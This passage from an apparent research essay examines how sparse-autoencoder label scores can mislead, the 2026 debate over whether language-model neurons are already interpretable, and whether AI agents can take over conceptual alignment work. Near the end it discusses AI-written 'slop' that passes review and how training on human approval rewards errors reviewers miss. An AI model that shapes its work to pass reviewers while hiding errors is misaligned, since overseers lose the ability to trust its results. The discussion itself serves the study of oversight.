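Even if every label score were accurate, their average could hide a bad dictionary. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrated this with an imaginary SAE. Most of its latents each fire on one pair of neighbouring words, such as "of the". The rest fire all the time with no describable pattern, and they alone reconstruct the activations.

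Take a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, whose activation vectors have 3,584 entries. Then 3,584 latents are enough to rebuild any vector, which leaves 127,488 to mark word pairs. Suppose that the labels for word pairs score 0.9 and the labels for the other latents score 0. The plain average is

$$\frac{127{,}488 \times 0.9 + 3{,}584 \times 0}{131{,}072} \approx 0.88$$

This looks excellent, although nobody can describe any of the latents that matter. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it fires. On a typical token, at most one word-pair latent fires, together with all 3,584 of the others. The weighted average is then

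$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 3{,}584 \times 0}{3{,}585} \approx 0.0003$$

Anyone who checked the number of active latents would notice the problem with this particular SAE. In a milder, more realistic case, 100 latents fire on any given token, and 30 of those firings come from a group of 100 latents that each fire on 30 percent of tokens. If labels for this group score 0.2 and all other labels score 0.9, the plain average is still 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69.

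Real SAEs have frequent latents that are hard to describe. When Smith and colleagues compared several designs, nearly all the SAEs became harder to interpret as more latents fired per token, according to the weighted average scores, though the plain averages showed no clear pattern. Smith and colleagues then changed the training penalty to discourage latents that fire on more than about a tenth of tokens. This removed most of the frequent latents and reduced accuracy slightly, and the weighted scores tended to improve.

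They were not sure this was progress. Some frequent latents may mean something that nobody has worked out yet, and the new penalty may only split one obscure latent into several rarer ones that are equally obscure. Weighting the average by frequency is a reasonable safeguard against such splitting, because the pieces would together fire as often as the original and lower the average by the same amount.

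### Labels that fit several latents

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, pointed out that an accurate label can still fail to distinguish one latent from another. McCann reanalysed the labels that researchers in an earlier project had written by hand for 722 latents from two small models. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 latents.

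A detection score cannot reveal this. It depends on the label and on where the latent fires, and no other latent enters the calculation.

The 82.1 percent figure probably exaggerates the problem. The "plural nouns" latents come from 18 places across two models. A network that represents whether a noun is plural will pass this information from layer to layer, so latents in different layers should have the same label. The collection also has many latents for singular and plural grammar. The ten latents labelled "she" in a single place are harder to justify. McCann expects duplicates to be even more common among labels written by language models but did not test this.

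McCann proposes a discrimination score to fix the problem. For each latent, a program finds the latents that fire on the most similar text. It then gives a language model pairs of passages, one where only that latent fires and one where only its neighbour fires, and the model must use the label to tell them apart. Suppose one latent fires on plural nouns in algebra and another on plural nouns in biology. The label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 for the first latent, no better than guessing, while "plural nouns in algebra" would score much higher.

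This is a stricter test of labels, but a faulty dictionary can still pass it. One of the experts who tried Kim and colleagues' DECODE system found a latent that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", and a second latent that fires on "state". The label "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'" would distinguish the two perfectly, although the boundary between them is arbitrary. Optimising the label would hide the fault in an exception clause. The expert noticed the problem by reading the two latents' passages side by side.

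*SAEExplainer* (2026) shows that a program can check machine-written labels for collisions too. It covers 2,000 latents from Llama 3.1 8B and measures how similar the labels are for latents whose directions are far apart. Neuronpedia's labels for such latents tended to be broad. A language model trained to write better labels gave them more distinct ones, while still giving related latents similar labels.

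### Text that a latent should fire on

A latent can also have a good label but activate on only some of the text that fits the label. Tian and colleagues found this when they tested latents on imitations of the passages that activate them. They measured each latent's sensitivity, which is the share of imitations that activated it. In one dictionary of a million latents, sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with label score.

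An ordinary detection test rarely exposes this fault because it picks its non-firing passages at random. Suppose one passage in a thousand contains a harmful request, and a latent labelled "harmful requests" fires on half of those. On average, 0.025 of every 50 random non-firing passages would contain a missed request, so about 39 tests out of 40 would include none and the latent would get full marks.

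The sensitivity test also leaves out many latents. Tian and colleagues excluded those that fired too rarely and those that often stopped firing on shortened passages. In dictionaries with a million latents, this removed 79 percent of the sample, so the results cover the minority that were easiest to test.

### Graders that can ignore the label

All these scores assume that the grader uses the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that the grader doesn't need the label in several public test sets. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for a GPT-2 dictionary, the firing passages are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of them because the software cuts each passage around that activation. The marks in non-firing passages almost never fall there.

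Chen tried a rule that uses neither the label nor the text and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. On tests for 500 latents, its accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had graded the labels. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks in the non-firing passages were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. Another rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969.

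OpenAI's 2023 data for neurons has a similar flaw. The five passages that activate each neuron most are listed first. A rule that predicts activity on those five passages scores 0.227, while GPT-4's published predictions score 0.160. Chen also found that in the current version of EleutherAI's pipeline, the explainer had already seen ten of the 50 test passages for each latent when it wrote the label.

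There is little sign that graders have exploited these clues. In the few passages where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, the language models rarely made the same mistake. Chen also compared one grader's scores for 49 latents on the stored passages with its scores on new passages cut at random points. The scores were lower on the new passages, but the two rankings of the latents were similar, with a correlation of 0.73.

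On the new passages, Chen also gave the grader labels that belonged to other latents. Its score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so the score does depend on the labels. Anyone can add this check to a labelling pipeline. If the wrong labels score nearly as well as the right ones, the test data contain a shortcut. The check doesn't measure whether the dictionary is good.

### Experts compared with scores

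Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether label scores miss faults in a dictionary. Three experts used DECODE to examine an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B. Each worked for about two hours and gave final verdicts on 85 to 106 latents by hand, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. In all three sessions, about 45 percent of latents ended up in the category "noisy activation", which is for latents that fire on passages with nothing in common. That percentage is uncertain, because each expert had put at most 25 latents in this category by hand.

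To measure accuracy, one of DECODE's developers examined 233 latents at greater length, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues then compared these judgments with the experts' results and with those of a rule based on automatic measures, mainly label scores. The rule recognised 10 percent of the noisy latents and classified 58 percent of them as well explained. In their sessions, the experts recognised between 67 and 87 percent of the noisy latents.

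This is good evidence that latents can pass on label scores even when careful readers reject them. But the experts were also stricter in general. Across their sessions, they accepted 55 to 75 percent of the latents that really were well explained, while the rule accepted 84 percent. On a combined measure over all five verdicts, the rule scored 0.36 and the individual experts scored between 0.37 and 0.41. Pooling the three experts' verdicts raised the score to 0.62, mostly because the verdicts they made by hand together covered all 233 latents.

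The rule also accepted average label scores as low as 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a stricter rule might have caught more of the noisy latents. The study also didn't include a language model that read the same passages and looked for faults in the dictionary. It therefore shows a weakness in the scores, but not that a person is needed to make up for it.

### Automating the better tests

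The best reply to premise 3 is that a computer can run nearly all of these controls. A program can train an SAE on a random network, shuffle labels, weight scores by firing frequency, or take non-firing passages from similar latents, all without a person judging individual latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues already treat such difficult non-firing passages as necessary for strong evidence that a label is right.

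Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so training their three restricted versions would add about a day and a half. They recommend training these versions on the same data as any new SAE, repeating the runs where possible and comparing each measure separately. McCann estimates that a discrimination score takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score, although reusing judgments across pairs of latents could save some of that.

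Automated controls can also account for chance. If someone tests 32,768 latents for a link with sentiment at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 1,600 will pass even if none has a real connection. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addressed this with "knockoffs". A program gives every latent a fake partner that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about sentiment. It then trains one classifier on the real and fake latents together and subtracts each fake's weight from its partner's.

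For a latent with no connection to sentiment, this difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of latents far below zero estimates how many are equally far above zero by chance. Enkhbayar examined the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M and set the cut-off so that no more than 10 percent of the selected latents should be false discoveries. The method selected 129 latents with differences of at least 0.158. At most 11 latents can have had differences of −0.158 or lower, because the method adds one to that number for safety, and 12 is 9.3 percent of 129, while 13 would exceed 10 percent.

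The guarantee assumes that the latents' activations are normally distributed, which is a poor description of latents that are often zero. Enkhbayar also goes too far in describing the other 75 percent of latents as noise or spurious correlations. A good latent for French text would fail this test because it has nothing to do with sentiment. The method controls errors in a search for one known property and cannot measure the quality of a whole dictionary.

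Premise 3 is therefore true of the average label score that most pipelines report, but not of every score a machine could compute. An agent that picks dictionaries by their plain average would choose DeepMind's imaginary SAE, at 0.88, over a sound one at 0.80. If it weighted the scores by frequency, it would choose the sound one without human intervention.

Critics can still defend a narrower version of the premise. Most of these controls test whether a label is specific, whether a latent is reliable, or whether the SAE found more than chance would produce. A dictionary can pass all of them and still misdescribe what the model learned. Suppose again that a model stores the day of the week on a circle rather than along a single direction, and that an SAE covers the circle with one latent for each day. Each label could distinguish its latent from the other six, and the latents might fire reliably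 on new text. If the model infers the day from context when the text doesn't name it, a random network would have nothing similar.

A program could also detect this error by checking whether the seven directions lie close to a plane, then moving the activations around the circle to see whether the model's answers advance one day at a time. But whoever designs this test must already have considered a circle as an alternative to seven separate features.

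## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons needed untangling

Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped convince the field of this, announced that he no longer believed it. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the study of the image classifier InceptionV1, and in 2023 he started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to label neurons. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates his announcement to 15 October.

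In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the classic evidence for superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, premise 2 of the critics' argument is true for a more basic reason than Google DeepMind's probing results suggested. Those results left open that a better dictionary might untangle the activations properly, but Cammarata thinks there was never much to untangle.

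### Two famous examples, read again

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output went to several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network saved space by using the same neurons to represent both cars and dogs.

This arrangement is useful only if a later layer can recover the car signal. Suppose a car adds 1 to each of four dog neurons, while a dog adds 1 to just one of them. A later neuron that sums all four and fires when the total is above 2 will fire for cars but not for dogs. Cammarata writes that nothing in the network reads the combination. He had seen only one circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

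Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that Cammarata now thinks the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as the front of a car or the face of a dog. In his account, their signal then goes to separate circuits that recognise cars and dogs. The neurons had looked like dog neurons because researchers studied them by generating images that activated them as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data had far more dogs than cars, so the generated images tended to look like dogs.

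Cammarata has a similar explanation for the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues found no theme connecting the two in 2020, but Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to Leiphone, fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat all excite it, while balls and wheels suppress it. The flames and the spray are the best evidence, because they look like neither cats nor cars. A V less obviously accounts for the cat legs that also excited the neuron in 2020, and "V-shaped" could describe many pictures. A stricter test would measure the neuron's response to cats and cars with no V in their outline, and to plain Vs.

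### Neurons that branch

Some neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect one thing, then something related to it, then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone describes a longer chain in an image model, where a neuron for canola flowers came to respond to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

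Superposition and recursive generalization are different explanations for why one neuron responds to two things. Under superposition, the network combines things because they seldom occur together and therefore rarely interfere, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from the combination. If recursive generalization is the reason, the things are related and a researcher can find out how.

But a few steps can connect almost anything. Canola and broccoli, for example, belong to the same genus, though this probably has nothing to do with the neuron. A neuron that acquires its meanings in the predicted order is much better evidence than a chain that someone thinks of afterwards. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training, and he says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. An agent could also run a null control by looking for chains between things that excite two different neurons.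 If those chains are just as convincing, the original ones are weak evidence.

Even if superposition is false, neurons may not be the right units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways a neuron can have several meanings. In one, features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could store cats along (0.7, 0.7) and cars along (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both subjects, although there are no more features than neurons. This layer would still need untangling, so Cammarata also needs direct evidence that neurons make sense as they are.

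### A retrained InceptionV1

Cammarata's clearest evidence comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that engineers had designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret.

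He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks had broader meanings, but he did not find them combining unrelated ones. For example, a single neuron in a small network might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for different kinds.

Leiphone describes a more extreme version of this test, which Cammarata also tried. He cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass it. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at particular angles.

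This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features overlapped only when they were usually absent. Nearly every photograph contains curves, so the theory doesn't clearly predict overlap in this layer. A better test would shrink a layer whose features are rare. The networks of different sizes partly provide this test, since any particular kind of car is much rarer than a curve.

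Other researchers have reached different conclusions about image models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers and separated some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. Cammarata found that SAE latents responded several times more broadly than the neurons did, according to Leiphone. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an older image classifier, principal components explain the network better than neurons and are easier for people to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is one of the old architectures he blames, but his claim would then apply only to well-designed networks.

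### Ninety percent of neuron poles

The estimate that attracted most attention is about language models. To understand it, it helps to know that neurons in most recent language models can be negative as well as positive. Each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input *x*:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here *g* and *u* are lists of learned weights. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If *g·x* is 3, the first factor is about 2.86, and the activation is about 5.7 when *u·x* is 2 and about −5.7 when *u·x* is −2. If *g·x* is −3, the activation stays within 0.3 of zero for both values of *u·x*. The neuron adds *a*(*x*) times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so its positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions.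 Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles".

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, his team estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related functions, and the team does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, his OpenAI project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0.

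The 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable, because the later one is for a different model, counts poles instead of neurons, and comes from different tools. A neuron with one function at its positive pole and an unrelated function at its negative pole would count as two successes. Counting the poles separately is reasonable, since they have opposite effects, but it makes a high percentage easier to reach.

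The number of jobs a neuron appears to have also depends on the definition of a job. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Counting weak activations yields more jobs than ignoring them. A neuron for the *Titanic* appeared to have unrelated jobs until a closer look showed that it often fires when the next word is "boat". The automated tool had missed this because it only examined the text before each activation. Cammarata advises against relying too heavily on a single number and says he put the number back in because early readers wanted one.

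*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) explains why such percentages are hard to compare. Researchers have called a unit monosemantic because it fires on coherent inputs, reliably detects one concept, fits a short description, has one causal role, or cannot be split further. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, because a research agent is easier to sell if networks are easy for agents to study. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, covers one such agent, which costs $1,000 a month. But the company has not always taken this side. In August 2025, it listed a research post called *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and Owen Lewis, one of the post's two authors, also worked on the November 2026 paper in favour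 of neurons. Balsam expects researchers to need several tools, with neurons suitable for only some parts of a model.

### Measurements on a larger model

That paper is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote and Goodfire published on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer (the part of a language model that contains neurons) has many separate groups of neurons called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them.

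The team first tested how many neurons matter at once. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. Arora and colleagues had already found that a language model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAEs, and built a system that traces circuits through neurons.

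Next, the team studied what neurons do when they fire strongly. They traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later ones used it, and grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping activations by cause and effect improves on reading the passages that activate a neuron, because it can show that the neuron plays the same role in two unlike passages. The team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic.

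Research agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that fired the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. A model also used the descriptions to write passages that fired neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

A further test replaced a neuron's strong activations with those a model predicted from the description. Suppose switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible replacement would remove 0.008 of that increase. A description that achieves the paper's 73 percent figure would remove about 0.006. This is a harder test than most label scores because a description does well only if it captures the activity the model depends on. The 95 percent figure is less impressive because an overly broad description can pass a test against random text,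 as the "stop" example showed.

To judge whether any of this is special to neurons, researchers need to run the same analysis on other units. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their work on modes. A random direction mixes the activity of many neurons, so its activations should have a wide variety of causes and effects. If they also fell into one or two modes, the low numbers for neurons would be weak evidence that neurons are special. However, the paper's abstract gives no such comparison for its main results. It doesn't report the loss from removing weak activations along other directions, or the accuracy of descriptions of random directions or SAE latents.

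### What neurons add to the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives Cammarata some support from outside Goodfire. It looks mainly at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on questions about the author of a Gospel (John), and in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an existing automated label for its input doesn't mention the name.

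In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which answers the worry that each layer might have its own code. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally stood for related concepts, so a person could still follow them.

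The 1 percent figure relies on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, an Anthropic method that translates a model's internal activity into words by estimating its effect on later activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the lens averages over some very noisy positions in the text, which can corrupt its readings, and built a version that is less affected by them. With any such lens, a neuron that adds "John" together with something no word describes may look as if it has a single meaning.

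*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received extra training.

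Neurons have the same weakness at detection that led Google DeepMind to cut back its work on SAEs, though neurons require neither labelled examples nor a dictionary. Marks's reply to DeepMind, that detection tasks may not require understanding the model, also applies to neurons.

### How many neurons a prediction takes

The sparsity result in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token. The study fixed the acceptable rise in loss at the same 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

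| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose steeply.

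The Goodfire model also looks less sparse under stricter counting. It has a shared expert that processes every token, which the original test left untouched. When inneratom-ai included this expert, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, up from 7.8 percent originally. The share fell to 12 percent when they ranked all the neurons together.

They also examined two other mixture-of-experts models, where neurons in experts seem very selective but receive only the tokens that the router sends them. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The researchers have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

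The numbers in the table are compatible with single neurons being easy to understand and with Cammarata's view that each has one main job. The difficulty is in putting them together. Even with a perfect description of each neuron, accounting for almost everything behind one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model would mean considering 286,000 neurons. Researchers usually ask narrower questions, such as why a model named the wrong city, and a much smaller circuit may be enough to answer those. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 percent estimate itself in a labelling study.

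testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different objection to Goodfire's results. Much of the point of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which texts the researchers used. The post asks for tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, strings that are known to make models malfunction, and patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt in front of it.

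The concern is reasonable because averages can hide rare failures. A 2.9 percent rise in loss could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that 99 percent of tokens were unaffected and the loss on the remaining 1 percent nearly quadrupled. If those few tokens were in jailbreaks, the weak activations that Goodfire removed would be the ones a safety researcher most needed to see.

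### Superposition somewhere else

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with much of what Cammarata says about neurons but thinks something like superposition occurs in the residual stream. She limits this claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a network with spare capacity.

The residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 1.3 million neurons across all layers write to a residual stream only a few thousand entries wide. The other main consideration is noise from overlapping features. A neuron can remove this noise by staying near zero until its input is strong enough. If the neurons also mixed features, the noise would build up, and Linsefors doubts that correcting it would be worthwhile.

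Experiments on toy networks leave this question open. One small network appeared to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this apparent ability to an accidental mixing of the inputs, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. *Computation in superposition*, by contrast, describes a network that learned to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames partly by computing in superposition, though some of its neurons used a strategy that involved no superposition.

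Linsefors also cites evidence from a language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, a Goodfire project she worked on, applied a newer form of parameter decomposition to the model's weights and found fewer active parts than neurons in the MLP layers. If the neurons were computing in superposition, one would expect more parts than neurons. But this method, like an SAE, is trained to find a sparse and simple description, so the number of parts may partly reflect that objective.

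If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's argument doesn't make all SAEs unnecessary. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs for Claude on the residual stream, which has no neurons to use instead. A researcher could still avoid an SAE by tracing the neurons that write to and read from the stream, but that would not cover attention, which moves information between tokens.

### Good scores for rival units

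By late 2026, automated scores supported three incompatible ways of dividing up a model. Goodfire's descriptions of neurons were 95 percent accurate when tested against random text. In a similar test, Korznikov and colleagues' labels had scored nearly as well, both for ordinary SAE latents and for latents whose directions were kept close to random ones. The models and graders differed, so the differences between these scores mean little. But anyone who took such a score as proof that a unit is real would have to accept neurons and both kinds of latent as real.

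An accurate description of a unit doesn't show that the unit is the right one to describe. Suppose a network has a single neuron for cars, and an SAE divides its activity between a latent for sports cars and a latent for trucks. The three labels could all be correct. To choose between the neuron and the latents, a researcher has to find out whether later layers treat sports cars and trucks differently. Comparing each label with its own unit's activity doesn't show this.

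In 2023, the scores seemed to be a good reason to abandon neurons, but three years later, with different models, better tools and easier comparison texts, neurons score very well.

Neurons have one advantage that doesn't depend on scores. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, whereas an SAE's latents depend on how researchers trained a second network. This makes neurons a sensible place to start, although the example of cats and cars stored at an angle shows that a network need not give each neuron a clear meaning. Tests that measure the effect on the model, such as replacing activations with predicted ones, are more informative. Researchers would have to run these tests on both neurons and latents, in the same model and on the same text, to decide between them.

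### What people did and what agents did

According to Leiphone, this reversal started when Cammarata noticed that messy-looking neurons became clearer each time the tools for viewing them improved, and began to wonder whether the tools were the problem. He had helped find the car-and-dog circuit in 2019, so he also knew how little evidence there had been. He spent many months looking at neurons and circuits before publishing the essay.

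Agents did much of the testing. Cammarata's team used them to trace signals through the car-and-dog circuit and switch off parts of it. At Goodfire, agents ran the experiments behind the neuron descriptions, and a judge model made the predictions from those descriptions. Shone and Dunlap started from three objections that human researchers had published, and used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for their practical tests.

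People and machines had also both contributed to the earlier view. In 2020, researchers saw dogs in generated images. In 2023, GPT-4's labels scored low, which made neurons look unreadable. The labeling pipeline could not have found a case like the "John" neuron because its designers had not set it up to examine what neurons add to the output.

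## Whether only human conceptual work exposes foundational errors

Premise 4 of the critics' argument is that only human-driven conceptual work would reveal that the assumptions behind the dictionary are false. Cammarata's change of mind about neurons seems to support this, because the idea came from a person. But agents did much of the testing, and nobody had earlier asked an agent to look for the mistake. Whether the premise is true depends on which part of the work people delegate to agents.

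### Four jobs to delegate

Take the earlier example of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that has one latent for each day of the week, although the model stores the days on a circle. Researchers could delegate four jobs:

1. *Labelling.* An agent describes when each latent fires: "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on.
2. *Running controls and baselines.* An agent shuffles the labels, repeats the procedure on a random network, and checks whether a linear probe detects Mondays better.
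3. *Proposing rival units of analysis.* An agent suggests that the model has one circular variable instead of seven separate features.
4. *Deciding to abandon the method.* An agent concludes that SAEs are the wrong tool and stops training them.

Neither an agent nor a person will discover the circle by only writing labels. Agents can also run any control that someone has described to them. The worry behind premise 4 therefore applies mainly to proposing rival units, which may take an idea nobody in the field has had, and to abandoning a method, which takes a judgment about whether further repairs are worthwhile. It also applies to controls nobody has thought of yet.

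These last two jobs can be done separately. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research without having a better way to divide up a model, and Sharkey and his colleagues were working on parameter decomposition before they could show it was better than SAEs.

### Why conceptual work is hard to hand over

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge it. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as intended, and some of it has a clear numerical score. Other work resembles biology or physics, where people ask whether an experiment was sound and whether an explanation fits the data. Carlsmith calls this "normal science", using the term more loosely than Kuhn did. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such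 work, and he expects this to make it harder to automate, because developers can't easily train or correct an agent if they can't tell its good work from its bad.

But much of the dispute about SAEs isn't conceptual in this sense. Carlsmith counts interpretability experiments as normal science. He considers Einstein's work on relativity a giant conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because other physicists could check it with mathematics and observations. By the same standard, the claim that a model stores weekdays on a circle is normal science, since an experiment can test it. The question of what the word "feature" should mean is closer to philosophy.

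Carlsmith's argument also creates a problem for premise 4. If people are bad at judging conceptual work, they may fail to expose a foundational error for the same reason they can't train an agent to expose one. He thinks people should automate empirical research first and use it to improve their methods for checking conceptual research.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is more pessimistic. His post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts from a comic video in which an expert can't convince a client that it's impossible to draw seven mutually perpendicular red lines, some of them in green ink. Wentworth thinks the client's ignorance is usually what limits delegation. Clients who don't understand a subject can't tell good work from bad, so they don't notice failures that need correcting. Someone who asks an agent for the best label for every latent may get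 those labels without ever learning that the latents were the wrong things to label.

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth uses "slop" to mean AI research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In one of his scenarios, a researcher invents a check for slop that doesn't measure what they intended. He thinks this usually happens in fields that nobody understands deeply. Average label scores fit this description, since people used them to compare dictionaries before anyone had tried them on large random networks.

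A reader of the earlier post replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were false, even a correct solution would fail to convince people, and open debate would be useless. The reader also suggested training an AI to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but wasn't sure this would carry over to subjects where nobody can check the result.

Wentworth is mainly concerned with controlling AI far more capable than people, where a failed test could be fatal. Researchers can safely test SAEs on existing models and have found many faults this way. But Wentworth's practical advice still applies. He wants people who delegate to learn more about the subject themselves, and thinks even partial knowledge helps.

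### Errors that reviewers share

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, gives reasons to expect more trouble from agents than from people on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One such task is steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing.

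One of their reasons is that training on human approval favours the mistakes that people miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90 percent of the time and 100 of a kind they catch 10 percent of the time. After review, 10 of the first kind and 90 of the second remain. Training the agent on these reviews discourages only the errors that reviewers notice, and reviewers can easily miss an assumption they share.

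Another reason is that agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 20 percent. More such studies would make a safety case look stronger without making the assumption more likely to be true.

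Bowkis and colleagues use the luminiferous ether to support their claim that a whole field can be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through this medium, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's rival theory of 1905. These physicists were all human, though, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make systematic errors too. They want developers to find ways of training agents to make difficult judgments reliably, rather than keep those judgments for humans.

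### Whether AI narrows what researchers study

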